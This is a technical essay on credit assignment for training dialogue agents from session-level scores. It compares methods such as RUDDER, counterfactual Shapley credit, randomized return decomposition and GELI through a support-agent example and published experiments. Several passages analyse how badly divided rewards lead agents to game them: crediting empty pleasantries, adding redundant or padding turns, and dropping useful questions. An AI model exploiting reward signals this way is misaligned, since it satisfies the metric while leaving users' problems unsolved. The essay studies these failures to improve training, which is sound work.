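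Take the agent that always answers but asks only half of the time. It immediately receives 0.9 for asking, then 0 for the answer that follows, because it was certain to answer. It receives 0.5 for answering without asking. When the customer reports whether the problem is solved, a final correction brings the total to 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. After a question and an answer, for example, the correction is 0.1 or -0.9. Arjona-Medina and colleagues include such a correction so that the totals match the original rewards even when the predictions are poor. A bad predictor can therefore slow learning, but it can't change the best policy.

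After any turn, the expected value of all later rewards is zero. The estimate $q^\pi(s_t,a_t)$ is already an average over everything the agent and the customer might do next, so on average the next estimate equals it:

$$E_\pi\big[q^\pi(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) - q^\pi(s_t,a_t) \,\big|\, s_t,a_t\big] = 0$$

A learner can then compare actions by averaging their immediate rewards, 0.9 against 0.5, without waiting for the end of the conversation. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that, among divisions whose rewards depend only on the current and previous steps, a division has no delayed rewards exactly when its expected rewards equal these differences. They also show that the ideal reward generally has to depend on more than the current situation and action, whereas most reinforcement learning theory assumes that rewards depend on those alone.

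The ideal rewards change as the agent learns. When credit is measured from the expected outcome at the start, the credit for asking falls from 0.2 to 0 once the agent asks every time, just as it does when a developer redraws the turn. But the credit for not asking also falls, from -0.2 to -0.4, so the gap between them, which training depends on, stays at 0.4.

In practice nobody knows $q^\pi$, so RUDDER trains an LSTM, a neural network with a memory, to predict the final outcome after every step. The reward for a step is the change in the prediction. This can fail through what Arjona-Medina and colleagues call explaining away. Suppose the customer's last message is "Thanks, that fixed it!" A network can predict the outcome from that message alone. Its prediction then jumps only at the end, and the question that made the difference gets no reward. The total is still correct, but the reward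 is as delayed as before.

To prevent this, RUDDER feeds the network the differences between successive steps instead of the full situation at each step. The method assumes that these differences are statistically independent, so a late one can't record what earlier ones contributed. In video games, the differences between successive images are fairly close to independent, although the network also gets the current image. An equivalent for conversations is harder to identify, since the customer's last message often sums up everything before it.

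Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER on small artificial tasks and on Atari games. In one of the artificial tasks, the agent makes 20 moves on a grid. Moving up and then right loses 50 points immediately but earns 150 at the end, for a total of 100. Any other start earns 50 points immediately and nothing later. RUDDER learned the better opening much faster than the alternatives, including potential-based shaping, and its lead appeared to grow exponentially with the delay. Shaping leaves the original late reward in place, so the learner still has to trace that reward back to the first two moves.

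The results on 52 Atari games are less clear. RUDDER learned faster than a standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), on 32 games and ended with higher scores on 29. If a coin flip decided each game, RUDDER would win 29 or more about a quarter of the time. The benefit was larger on four games that Arjona-Medina and colleagues selected for their long delays, such as Bowling, where the method ought to help. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that it may not help when rewards arrive promptly, that LSTMs struggle with very long sequences, and that prediction errors can introduce misleading rewards. The model of this kind that Early and colleagues tested was also poor at single steps.

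### Replaying an episode with the same luck

Telescoping credit follows the order of the turns. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, July 2026) combines the Shapley value with simulated alternatives, as Shah's Causal Agent Replay does. The main difference is that Li, Lee and Bareinboim keep as much of the original randomness as possible.

Their method starts from a recorded run with outcome Y. It picks a set of actions and replaces each with a new choice from a baseline policy, which during training is the agent's current policy. The remaining actions stay as recorded while the simulated run is in the same situation as the original. Whenever the situation and action both match the record, the simulation also reuses the recorded consequence, including any lucky or unlucky event. Otherwise, it draws a new consequence. The set's contribution is Y minus the simulated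 run's outcome, and each action's credit is its Shapley value over all such sets. The credits sum to Y minus the outcome with every action replaced.

The support agent example shows the effect of reusing luck. Suppose again that the agent asks a question half of the time and always answers, and that a conversation scores 1 if it solves the problem and 0 otherwise. If the agent asked and succeeded, then when we redraw its choice, it asks again half of the time, which reproduces the recorded success. The other half of the time, it skips the question and succeeds with probability 0.5. The average score is 0.75, so asking gets a credit of 1 - 0.75 = 0.25, and the answer again gets 0. The same calculation for the other three cases gives the last column of this table. The middle column shows the uniform credit from subtracting the average outcome of 0.7.

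| Conversation | Uniform credit | Counterfactual Shapley credit for the choice to ask or not |
|---|---|---|
| Asked, solved | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Asked, not solved | -0.7 | -0.25 |
| Did not ask, solved | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Did not ask, not solved | -0.7 | -0.45 |

In both columns, asking the question averages 0.2 and not asking averages -0.2, so both favor asking. But counterfactual credit gives only 0.05 to a conversation that succeeds by luck without the question, and it reduces the penalty for asking in a conversation that fails by bad luck from 0.7 to 0.25.

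The calculation assumes that once the simulated run departs from the record, its chance events are independent of those in the record. Li, Lee and Bareinboim correctly note that a developer can describe any standard decision problem this way without changing its best policy. But this is one of several causal models that fit the same data. A patient customer in the recorded conversation would presumably also have been patient if the agent had skipped the question, and the credits would be different under a model that includes this.

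Li, Lee and Bareinboim also present a theorem that their credits preserve the best policy. This is another case of return equivalence, since the credits sum to the outcome minus a baseline. They state the theorem's main lemma for a learner that adjusts each action using only that action's own credit, but the proof begins by adding up all the credits, so it supports the claim only for a learner that uses the whole sum.

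The theorem works if the developer holds the baseline fixed while comparing policies. If the baseline is instead always the current policy, an agent that always asks gets an average total of 0.9 - 0.9 = 0, and an agent that never asks gets 0.5 - 0.5 = 0, so every policy is equally good. With the half-asking agent as the fixed baseline, the agent that always asks gets 0.2 and the agent that never asks gets -0.2. Training holds the baseline fixed implicitly, because each update treats the simulated baseline outcome as a constant.

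They tested the credits inside PPO on small tasks with known solutions. In the first task, an agent takes 100 actions, but only the first and sometimes the last matter. The first action chooses between a branch where the right final action earns a reward of 1 and a branch that gives about the same reward half the time, at random. Without added noise, several older methods did as well as the new one or better. When random noise with a standard deviation of 3 was added to every reward, the new method succeeded most often and ordinary PPO failed. Each training episode took twice as much computation because of the simulated run, but the new method needed at most a quarter as many episodes.

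The second task was a chain of up to 25 steps in which every step had to be correct. At each step, the learner could take a shortcut that ended the run with just under half the final reward. All methods started with one recorded success. The older methods' performance collapsed by 15 steps, and only the combination of the new credits and a procedure that replays the most informative runs worked on chains longer than 10. Performance still fell on the longest chains, because replacing a few actions at random almost always breaks the chain, which gives the learner little information. The method needed fewer episodes than the others, but it used 16 simulated runs per episode, so it did not save simulation overall.

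In a third experiment, which involved no training, Li, Lee and Bareinboim calculated credits for a 13-step run in which an agent picks up a key, opens a door and walks to a goal. With a baseline that acts at random, the credit was nearly equal across the steps, because a random agent would probably have failed at any of them. With a baseline that walks towards the goal but ignores walls, the steps after the door received almost no credit. The key and the door received similar credit under both baselines, even though picking up the key earns no reward by itself.

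These tasks have at most seven actions and a few hundred situations, and the simulator can return to any situation exactly. Conversations almost never return to the same situation once a message has changed, so there would be far fewer recorded chance outcomes to reuse. A developer would also need a simulated customer for every alternative, and simulated customers introduce errors.

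## When does a division that adds up teach the wrong behaviour?

Dividing a conversation's score among its turns leaves the best policy unchanged if the credits add up to the score in every possible conversation and the learner maximizes their sum without discounting later turns. Common training methods break one of these conditions. If a reward model scores each turn without seeing the rest, or a developer rescales the credits afterwards, the credits don't add up to the score. If each turn is trained only on its own credit, the learner isn't maximizing the sum. Differences in conversation length can break both conditions.

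### A reward model that sees one turn at a time

A turn-local reward model scores each turn without access to the turns it interacts with, so it gives the support agent's question the same reward whether or not an answer follows. Gaon and Brafman (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, describe a task that no turn-local model can reward correctly. A robot earns a reward for bringing coffee only if somebody asked for it earlier and hasn't received it yet. A model that scores only the delivery must give the same reward for a requested cup as for a second cup that nobody requested.

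Developers usually fit such a model to the scores of logged conversations. The standard method is least squares, which chooses a baseline b and a fixed reward r for each kind of turn so that the average of this squared error is as small as possible:

$$\Big(R - b - \sum_t r(\text{turn}_t)\Big)^2$$

Suppose the log contains equal numbers of support conversations with only the question, only the answer, both, and neither. The best fit then gives a chance of success of 0.10, plus 0.2 for a question and 0.5 for an answer. The table compares these predictions with the true chances. It does the same for the link and the typed-out information, which are substitutes, and for the two fixes that undo each other.

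| Turns present | Question and answer: true | Fitted | Substitutes: true | Fitted | Clash: true | Fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| First only | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Second only | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The fitted rewards equal the Shapley values in all three examples because least squares, given equal numbers of each conversation, also averages a turn's effect with and without the other turn. But all twelve totals are wrong. An unused question raises the predicted score from 0.1 to 0.3, although it doesn't help the customer. An agent that couldn't answer, perhaps because it couldn't open the customer's account, would still learn to ask. With the substitutes, a redundant second message raises the predicted score from 0.75 to 1.25. The agent would keep sending it even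 if each extra message annoyed the customer, as long as the annoyance lowered the score by less than 0.5.

In the clash example, each fix gets a reward of zero and the model predicts the same score for every conversation, so the agent has no reason to prefer sending one fix, which works 80% of the time, to sending both, which works 20% of the time. The model's largest error here is 0.3, and an agent that sends both fixes loses 0.6, the largest loss an error of that size can cause. In the question-and-answer example, the largest error is 0.1, and asking and then answering still ranks first.

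#### The rewards depend on the log

A turn's fitted reward also changes with the mix of conversations in the log. If the agent decides independently whether to ask and whether to answer, with probabilities $p_Q$ and $p_A$, the least-squares rewards are

$$r(\text{question}) = 0.4\,p_A, \qquad r(\text{answer}) = 0.3 + 0.4\,p_Q$$

With the same customers, the same question is worth 0.36 in logs from an agent that answers 90% of the time, but 0.04 in logs from one that answers 10% of the time.

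For the clashing fixes, the reward can even change sign depending on how often the agent sends them. Suppose the agent sends each fix in a quarter of conversations. The two rarely occur together, so each gets a reward of 0.3, and the predicted scores are 0.275 for neither, 0.575 for one and 0.875 for both. Sending both looks best, although it is actually tied with sending neither for worst. If the agent sends each fix in three quarters of conversations, each reward becomes -0.3 and sending neither looks best. A developer who trained an agent hard on one fit, collected new conversations and fitted again could see the agent switch between sending both fixes and sending neither.

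Small policy changes are safer, because the damage comes from pushing the policy far from the conversations used to fit the model. As long as the agent's choices are independent, each fitted reward equals the average difference that the turn makes at the current mix of choices. A learner that changes its policy slightly and then refits the model therefore moves in the right direction, except when the mix is exactly half and half, where it doesn't move.

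A division can also teach the wrong behaviour when it fits the logs perfectly. Suppose the agent in the logs never asks a question and then leaves without answering. Only three kinds of conversation remain, and least squares fits them all exactly with a baseline of 0.2, plus 0.3 for an answer and 0.4 for a question. The predicted score for asking and then leaving is now 0.6, higher than the 0.5 for answering without asking. The true score for asking and then leaving is 0.2, but no logged conversation contradicts the prediction.

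Or suppose all four kinds of conversation occur, and the agent writes "Glad I could help!" in exactly those where it both asked and answered. Least squares again fits perfectly, giving 0 to the question, 0.3 to the answer and 0.4 to the pleasantry. The pleasantry gets all the credit for the interaction between the question and the answer, though it contributes nothing. An agent trained on these rewards can skip the question, answer, add the pleasantry and get a predicted 0.9, while half of its customers still have their problem.

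According to *Truly Deterministic Policy Optimization* (2022), step-by-step rewards can approximate a score that depends on a whole trajectory, such as its median or maximum, but this usually takes a lot of engineering and leads to undesired behavior in the policy.

#### Letting the model see the history

The obvious fix is to show the reward model the earlier turns. It can then reward an answer more if the answer follows a question, and get the total right for every conversation. The memory in Early and colleagues' reward models served this purpose.

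The policy needs the history as well. Early and colleagues also trained agents on the true rewards while hiding the relevant past from them, and these agents did poorly. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Delayed Rewards* (2021) warns of the same problem for policies that see only the current situation when the reward depends on a whole interval. A language model normally has the history already, since it reads the conversation so far before writing each message. A separate reward model may receive only the latest turn, or that turn with a short summary, and then it can make all the mistakes above.

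An agent trained on a memory model that only partly works may learn only part of its task. Early and colleagues trained agents to land a simulated craft, spend 50 steps on the pad, and then take off again and hover. Agents trained on any of the three memory models eventually earned the maximum score for time on the pad, but only those trained on the best model reliably learned to hover. The others almost never scored anything for hovering.

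### Learning per-turn rewards from totals

Three algorithms for return decomposition make the turn-local assumption. They come from robotics and games, where it is much more reasonable than in conversation. A robot's reward at each moment depends on its current situation and action, and its score for a run is often a sum, such as the distance covered.

*Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (2020) estimates the rewards by least squares, as in the support example. If the score is a sum, the estimates approach the true rewards as data accumulates. But each trajectory has only one score, so a 64-turn agent run gives a single number from which to estimate 64 rewards. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, point out that many different sets of rewards may fit the data while giving the policy little useful guidance.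 Least squares has little bias when its assumption holds, but high variance.

#### Uniform redistribution

Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, avoid the regression altogether. Their method, Iterative Relative Credit Refinement (IRCR), rewards a step with the average score of all the trajectories that contain it:

$$r(s,a) = E\big[R \mid (s,a) \text{ occurs in the trajectory}\big]$$

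The method first rescales the scores to lie between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest seen so far. The averages then improve as the agent collects more experience. On a 50-by-50 grid where the only feedback was the final distance from the goal, sensible rewards gradually emerged along the route from start to goal. The rewards stayed unreliable in distant corners, which didn't matter because the agent had no need to go there.

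In larger tasks the same situation rarely recurs, so there is nothing to average and each step takes the score of its own trajectory. Gangwani and colleagues rely on a neural network that estimates long-run values to smooth out the differences. In conversations, nearly every message is new, so this scoring comes close to the uniform credit that GRPO starts from.

Averages vary less than regression coefficients, but they are biased because a step gets credit for whatever usually accompanies it. In the logs with the pleasantry, "Glad I could help!" has the highest average of any message, 0.9. Least squares also wrongly credited the pleasantry there, because the question and the answer interact. If the outcome had been a sum of the messages' separate effects, least squares would have given the pleasantry no credit, but averaging would still have given it some.

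Uniform credit also understates real differences between actions. For a fair comparison of the methods, suppose every support conversation has two turns. The agent either asks or sends a holding message on the first turn, then either answers or sends a holding message on the second, and all four combinations are equally common. If each turn gets half of its conversation's score, the average credit on the first turn is 0.275 for asking and 0.175 for holding, and on the second turn it is 0.35 for answering and 0.1 for holding. The gaps are 0.1 and 0.25, half of those least squares finds. With T turns, the gaps shrink by a factor of T.

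#### Randomized return decomposition

Ren and colleagues combine the two approaches. Randomized return decomposition (RRD) picks K of a trajectory's T steps at random, adds up their predicted rewards and multiplies by T/K to estimate the total. Training then minimizes the squared difference between this estimate and the score. The original aim was to save computation, since the reward model needs to process only K steps at a time. But the random choice also changes what the model learns, because Ren and colleagues prove that the expected loss is

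$$\underbrace{\Big(R - \sum_t r_t\Big)^2}_{\text{least squares}} + \underbrace{T^2\,\mathrm{Var}(r_t)\cdot\frac{1}{K}\Big(1-\frac{K-1}{T-1}\Big)}_{\text{penalty for unequal rewards}}$$

where the variance is taken across the steps of the trajectory. A few random steps can predict the total well only if all the steps have similar rewards, so the method penalizes differences. With K = T the penalty disappears and RRD is plain least squares. With K = 1 it gives every step the average of R/T over the trajectories that contain it, provided that all trajectories have the same length.

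In tests on simulated robots, Ren and colleagues used 64 of up to 1,000 steps, which reduces the penalty to about 1.5% of its size at K = 1. Even this small penalty helped RRD learn faster than plain least squares in most tasks, and RRD's final policies were usually better than IRCR's. Larger values of K generally did better, though the gains became marginal beyond a certain size.

Accepting some bias to reduce variance is sensible when credit is spread evenly over a thousand small movements, but less so when one turn decides the outcome. Suppose a 64-turn run scores 1 because of a single good question, so the question should get a reward of 1 and the other 63 turns should get 0. RRD's penalty for this correct division is T/K - 1, which is 7 when K = 8, while the penalty for giving every turn 0 is only 1. If the other turns stay at 0, RRD does best by giving the question 0.125. The correct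 division's penalty stays above 1 until K reaches half the length of the run.

The robot experiments also can't test how these methods handle interactions between steps, because the experimenters took tasks with a reward at every step, hid the individual rewards, and showed the learner only their sum at the end. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, say that the outcome is a sum in most cases. That is plausible for walking robots, but the evidence from conversations suggests otherwise.

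#### Newer variants

Lin and colleagues nevertheless loosen the assumption. Their method, Diaster, cuts a trajectory in two at any point and requires the rewards of the two pieces to sum to the score. A piece's reward need not be a sum over its steps, so a question and an answer can interact within a piece. But if the cut falls between them, no fixed reward for the first piece works in both of the following cases. When the second piece contains the answer, replacing the question with a holding message lowers the total from 0.9 to 0.5, so the first piece's reward must fall by 0.4. When the second piece contains a holding message instead, the total is 0.2 with or without the question, so the first piece's reward must stay the same. The conflict disappears if the second piece includes the customer's reply, because an answer to "It's an X200" is then a different piece from an answer to silence.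 To get a reward for a single step, Diaster averages over the histories that lead to each situation, so it still depends on the situation to contain some information about the past.

*Likelihood Reward Redistribution* (Xiao and Jiao, 2025) models uncertainty by replacing each step's single reward with a probability distribution. *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) develops this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. Xiao and Yu criticize earlier methods for treating the rewards of different steps as independent, and show that successive rewards are correlated in several robot tasks.

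Xiao and Yu's method gives each step a training target equal to the trajectory's score minus the predicted rewards of all the other steps. A step's error is its target minus its own predicted reward. This equals the score minus the predicted total, so every step has the same error. The Gaussian process determines how strongly each step responds to it. With little noise, two nearly identical steps each respond about half as strongly as a step unlike any other in the trajectory. Xiao and Yu prove that ordinary least squares is the special case without correlations or noise, and they report faster learning and better policies than earlier methods on several simulated robots.

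Steps can have correlated rewards without interacting, though. A robot that is moving fast now will probably be moving fast a moment later, so its successive rewards are similar even if its score is exactly their sum. The support agent's question and answer interact because one changes the value of the other. Xiao and Yu still assume that the score is approximately a sum, and they give each step a reward that depends only on that step's situation and action. If neither includes the question, an answer gets the same reward whether or not the question was asked.

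### Training each turn on its own credit

Suppose the credits are accurate and add up in every conversation, but the developer trains each turn to maximize only its own credit, ignoring the credit of later turns. This own-share training is convenient because the developer can train a reward model to predict the credit of a single message, then improve the policy one message at a time without running a whole conversation. But it amounts to discounting with γ = 0, so it breaks the condition that the learner must maximize the undiscounted sum.

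At the start of a conversation, the support agent can ask its question or answer at once. Asking and then answering solves the problem 90% of the time, while answering at once solves it 50% of the time. But the question's Shapley value is 0.2, while an answer on its own gets a credit of 0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3. An agent that compares these two numbers learns not to ask, which raises its credit by 0.1 but lowers its success rate by 40 percentage points.

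The table shows the results under other rules, and how they change if an answer on its own succeeds 60% of the time. Order-spoken credit is calculated here as if the conversation stopped after each turn, and expected outcome as if the agent always followed its question with an answer that uses the reply.

| Number compared | Ask (lone answer 0.5) | Answer at once | Ask (lone answer 0.6) | Answer at once |
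|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.4 |
| Order-spoken credit | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Leave-one-out credit | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Expected outcome | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Order-spoken credit does even worse than the Shapley value, because an agent that stops after asking has achieved nothing. Leave-one-out credit makes the right choice when a lone answer succeeds half of the time, but only by luck. It compares what the question adds to the answer with what the answer adds to saying nothing, and the agent's decision depends on neither difference. Asking is the better choice whenever a lone answer succeeds less than 90% of the time, but leave-one-out favors it only below 55%, and the Shapley value only below about 43%.

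Requiring credits to add up contributes to the problem. The two turns' leave-one-out credits, 0.4 and 0.7, total 1.1, but there is only 0.7 to divide, so at least one turn must get less credit than the outcome would lose without it. In own-share training, that shortfall is a reason to drop the turn. Lifting the requirement alone doesn't solve the problem, as the leave-one-out figures show.

A division that adds up can still teach the right behaviour. RUDDER's telescoping credit adds up, and training each step on its own share alone is still safe because Arjona-Medina and colleagues designed the credit so that the later rewards, which the learner ignores, average zero. *RREDCoT* (2026) applies the same condition to segments of a reasoning model's written reasoning, and uses known reference answers to help estimate the expected score. When the score is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise,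 such an estimate is easier to get than a prediction of how a customer will respond.

Expected outcomes also have a weakness, because they depend on how well the current policy uses the reply to its question. If the agent ignores the reply and sends the same general answer as before, asking first succeeds half of the time, the same as answering immediately, so the question looks worthless. If the agent often fails to answer after asking, the question looks harmful. If it answers with probability s, the expected outcome of asking is 0.2 + 0.7s, which exceeds 0.5 only when s is above about 43%. An agent that follows up less often than that learns to ask less, so it has fewer chances to discover what a follow-up is worth. Training on the whole sum has the same weakness, because it also averages over what the current policy does next.

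#### Counting later turns

Own-share training is safer if the learner gives later credit some weight. If it multiplies the next turn's credit by γ, asking is worth 0.2 + 0.5γ with Shapley credits, which is more than 0.3 when γ exceeds 0.2. With order-spoken credits, γ has to exceed 0.43. The minimum γ rises with the delay, reaching 0.92 if the answer comes ten turns after the question and earns the whole 0.7.

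With γ = 1, which satisfies the theorem, even a poor division does no lasting harm. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) trains a dialogue agent this way, with potential-based rewards for each turn and a second network that predicts the later rewards to reduce noise. If the potential undervalues a clarifying question, a later turn's reward includes the missing amount, and training still credits it to the question. The credits therefore only have to make learning faster, whereas in own-share training they have to be right.

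### Rescaling the credits

Neural networks train more smoothly when rewards have a similar scale, so developers often rescale them. Multiplying every credit in every conversation by the same positive number doesn't change how policies rank, because it multiplies every policy's total by that number. But if developers rescale each conversation's credits separately, the totals are no longer proportional to the conversations' outcomes.

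The support agent's credits are 0.2 for the question and 0.5 for the answer. If a developer rescales each conversation's credits so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, the question gets 0, as if it had made no difference. Subtracting the conversation's average and dividing by its standard deviation is worse, because the question then gets -1. In own-share training, the agent then learns to avoid the question, even though its credit was positive, because the answer had more.

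Normalizing credits within each conversation also removes the comparison between good and bad conversations. Suppose that two turns in a conversation that went badly had credits of -0.5 and -0.2. Stretching changes these to 0 and 1, the same as in the successful conversation, so the less harmful turn of the failed conversation gets as much credit as the most useful turn of the successful one. If the developer instead subtracts each conversation's average credit, the credits in every conversation sum to zero. All policies then get the same total, and a learner that maximizes the sum has nothing to learn from.

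*ReviBranch* (2025) contains a real example. It trains a program to make choices in branch-and-bound, a search method for hard optimization problems. It redistributes each run's total reward among the L steps using importance weights $w_i$, then rescales the result:

$$r_i = \frac{0.8\,(L\,w_i - 1)}{L-1} - 0.9$$

Rescaling gives every step a reward between -0.9 and -0.1, whatever the run originally scored. A run of 100 steps must then total between -90 and -10, and a run of 1,000 steps between -900 and -100, so the new total largely reflects the number of steps. This may do little harm in branch-and-bound, where a shorter search is usually better. Under the same formula, a support agent would mostly learn to end conversations quickly, whether or not it had solved the problem. SAVOIR, a method for training dialogue agents, also rescales its Shapley values.

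Rescaling across a whole batch of conversations is milder, but it can still give credit to a turn that had no effect. If credits in the batch range from -0.5 to 0.5 and the developer maps this range to 0 to 1, a turn with no effect gets 0.5. This is harmless if all conversations have the same number of turns, since each total rises by the same amount, but an agent that can add turns earns 0.5 for each useless one. Li, Lee and Bareinboim's counterfactual Shapley method avoids this by dividing by the batch's standard deviation without subtracting the mean, so zero still means that an action had no effect.

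Lin and colleagues prove that the best policy stays the same if the estimated value of each action shifts by an amount that depends only on the situation before the action. It is therefore safe to subtract the outcome expected from the conversation so far. The proof doesn't cover subtracting the average credit of the finished conversation, because that average also depends on the action and everything that follows.

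### Conversations of different lengths

An efficient rule divides a fixed total, so more turns mean less for each. Suppose a quick approach takes two turns and solves 60% of problems, while a careful approach takes six turns and solves 90%. Suppose also that no problem gets solved without the agent and that the turns share the total equally. Each turn then gets 0.3 under the quick approach and 0.15 under the careful one. A learner that maximizes the sum compares 0.6 with 0.9 and correctly chooses the careful approach, but own-share training chooses the quick one because its share per turn is larger.

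Shapley values have the same problem. If a task succeeds only when the agent gets all ten turns right, each turn gets a credit of 0.1. A one-turn shortcut that works a fifth of the time gets 0.2 on average. Training each turn on its own share would therefore make the agent abandon a procedure that always works for one that usually fails. The distortion grows as the credit is split among more necessary steps, so it is often worst on long agent tasks, where better training is most needed.

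Splitting the score equally also reduces the blame each turn receives as a conversation gets longer. If a failed conversation scores -1 and ends after two turns, each turn gets -0.5. If the agent extends the conversation to ten turns, each gets -0.1. An agent trained on each turn's share alone has an incentive to keep talking once it has failed.

If every turn gets the full score, as in IRCR, the quick approach gets 0.6 per turn and the careful one 0.9, so own-share training now favours the careful approach. But the credits no longer add up to the outcome, and a learner that sums them can favour a longer approach with worse outcomes. The careful approach totals 5.4 over six turns, while a rambling approach that solves only 60% of problems totals 6.0 over ten.

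Gangwani and colleagues derive IRCR for tasks that never end, where a learner with discount factor γ effectively looks ahead 1/(1 - γ) steps from every point. The full score is then a constant multiple of an equal share, so leaving out the division by length does no harm. Ren and colleagues likewise assume equal lengths when they show that RRD with K = 1 gives each step the average of R/T. If lengths vary, the same calculation gives a step the average score of its trajectories divided by their average length. For a turn that appears in one two-turn success and one ten-turn failure, the average of R/T is 0.25, but RRD gives 0.5/6, or about 0.08. A support agent largely controls how long a conversation lasts, so neither assumption holds for it.

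## What happened when dialogue agents were trained on divided session scores?

Nobody knows the true credit of an utterance, so to judge a division of the score, most dialogue experiments evaluate the agent trained with it. In most of these experiments, researchers divide each recorded conversation's score among its utterances and train a reward model to predict an utterance's credit from the text up to that point. They then train a language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

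### A good fit to the total, and a worse agent

*Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) used CANDOR, a collection of 1,656 video calls that average 31 minutes and 159 turns. After each call, the participants rated how positive or negative they had felt overall, on a scale out of 100. Lee and colleagues treated one person's rating as the outcome of the other person's utterances.

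The experiments included three older methods of dividing the rating: RUDDER, IRCR and randomized return decomposition (RRD). Each method's error was measured as the squared difference between the rating and the sum of the predicted rewards. Always guessing the average rating gives an error of 245, equivalent to missing by about 16 points. RRD reduced this to 172, or about 13 points. RUDDER (286) and IRCR (394) did worse than guessing the average.

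Lee and colleagues then used the RRD reward model to train Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Crowd workers read an excerpt from a call, followed by several possible replies, and selected every reply that matched a given description. They reported an emotional connection to 21% of the RRD agent's replies and 31% of the replies from Llama 2 without this training.

A follow-up, *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025), reports a similar comparison with more agents. It also used excerpts from SODA, a set of short social dialogues written by GPT-3.5, and ESConv, in which people give each other emotional support. The table shows how often workers ticked each agent's replies, in percent. The methods in the last three rows are described below.

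| Credit used in training | Squared error of the total | Connection (CANDOR) | Would talk again (CANDOR) | Connection (SODA) | Connection (ESConv) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | 20.7 | 16.3 | 6.0 | 17.0 |
| RRD | 172 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 19.9 |
| Listener's face only | 1,546 | 12.7 | 9.3 | 6.0 | 29.0 |
| RRD and listener's face (GELI) | 177 | 27.0 | 23.3 | 7.0 | 35.1 |
| Divided by a language model (LLM-GELI) | 25 | 23.7 | 20.0 | 4.7 | 28.1 |

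Of the three older methods, RRD fitted the total session score best, yet the agent trained with it did far worse on CANDOR than before training. One of its replies was "Totally cool, I oh, uh, totally agree with you. Real cool." Workers judged 69% of its replies sensible, down from 94%.

Lee and colleagues found that RRD's rewards barely varied between utterances and often converged to the mean. This is probably why the agent failed. A reward model can get fairly close to most ratings by giving every utterance about the same small reward, but the remaining differences may be mostly noise. Reinforcement learning then pushes the agent towards whatever scores slightly higher. Both papers also list score normalization, which would enlarge small differences, among their training settings.

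A better fit might still not have been enough, because both papers use own-share training. With that training, dividing the score isn't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, even if the credits add up perfectly.

The human evaluation was also limited because workers judged single replies to recorded excerpts, and nobody held a whole conversation with the agents and rated it afterwards. The experiments therefore didn't test whether training improved the rating that the researchers had divided. People's own replies in the CANDOR calls scored only 6.3% for connection, well below the untrained model's replies. Many of them were transcribed fragments such as "All right."

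### The listener's next reaction as credit

GELI, the method that Lee and colleagues propose, adds a second source of credit. Software classifies the listener's facial expression in response to each utterance, and the utterance gets 1 if the expression is positive and 0 otherwise. The reward model then minimizes a weighted mixture of two errors:

$$\lambda\Big(R - \sum_t r_t\Big)^2 + (1-\lambda)\,\text{average of } (f_t - r_t)^2$$

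R is the rating, $r_t$ is the predicted reward for an utterance, $f_t$ is the 0 or 1 from the listener's face, and λ sets the balance. RRD estimates the first term. The reward model receives only text, so it has to learn which kinds of utterance tend to please people.

Adding the face barely changed the reward model's fit to the total (177 instead of 172), but the agent's connection score on CANDOR rose from 2.7% to 27%. The improvement therefore probably came from how the model divided the total. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that how well a division matches the total is a poor guide to whether it is useful.

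The agent trained using facial expressions alone did worse than the untrained model on CANDOR but better on ESConv. Facial expressions are also a weak signal. When Lee and colleagues asked people to judge from the text alone whether an utterance would make the listener feel good, utterances that had met with a positive expression scored only slightly higher than the rest.

In text conversations, the user's next message can serve the same purpose as facial expressions. Lee and colleagues cite earlier chatbot research that used whether the user replied, how long the reply was, and how positive it sounded as signals. These signals are attractive because they arrive right after the turn they concern, so there is no need to divide a session score among turns.

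Scores based on the customer's next reaction can miss turns that help only later. When the support agent asks which printer the customer has, the customer replies "It's an X200", which is neither pleased nor annoyed. The customer says thanks only after the agent's answer, so the answer gets all the credit. As with order-spoken credit, an agent that maximizes only the next reaction has no reason to ask the question. Reply length is ambiguous too, because a customer may write a long message out of interest or because the last answer was confusing.

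Combining reactions with the final rating, as GELI does, could correct some of this. If conversations with clarifying questions get higher ratings than the customers' reactions predict, some utterances must get extra credit. But the final rating doesn't determine which ones, so the extra credit could still go to the answer.

### Asking a language model to divide the rating

*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* replaces the older methods with a prompt to OpenAI's o3-mini, which receives the transcript and the rating and gives each of the speaker's utterances a positive, negative or zero score. The prompt states that the scores must sum to the rating, but nothing enforces this. A smaller reward model then learns to predict the scores from the text.

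A second version adds descriptions of the listener's behavior, including pitch, gaze, nods and facial expressions. In one call, a speaker asks whether the other person has finished college. The text-only version gives the question neutral or slightly positive credit, while the second version gives it clearly negative credit. The paper suggests that the listener may have looked uncomfortable.

The prompt doesn't subtract a baseline from the rating. The survey asks about both positive and negative feelings, so a rating of 45 presumably describes a mildly unpleasant call, but the credits for its utterances must still add up to 45. The division therefore gives net positive credit to a conversation the listener would rather not have had.

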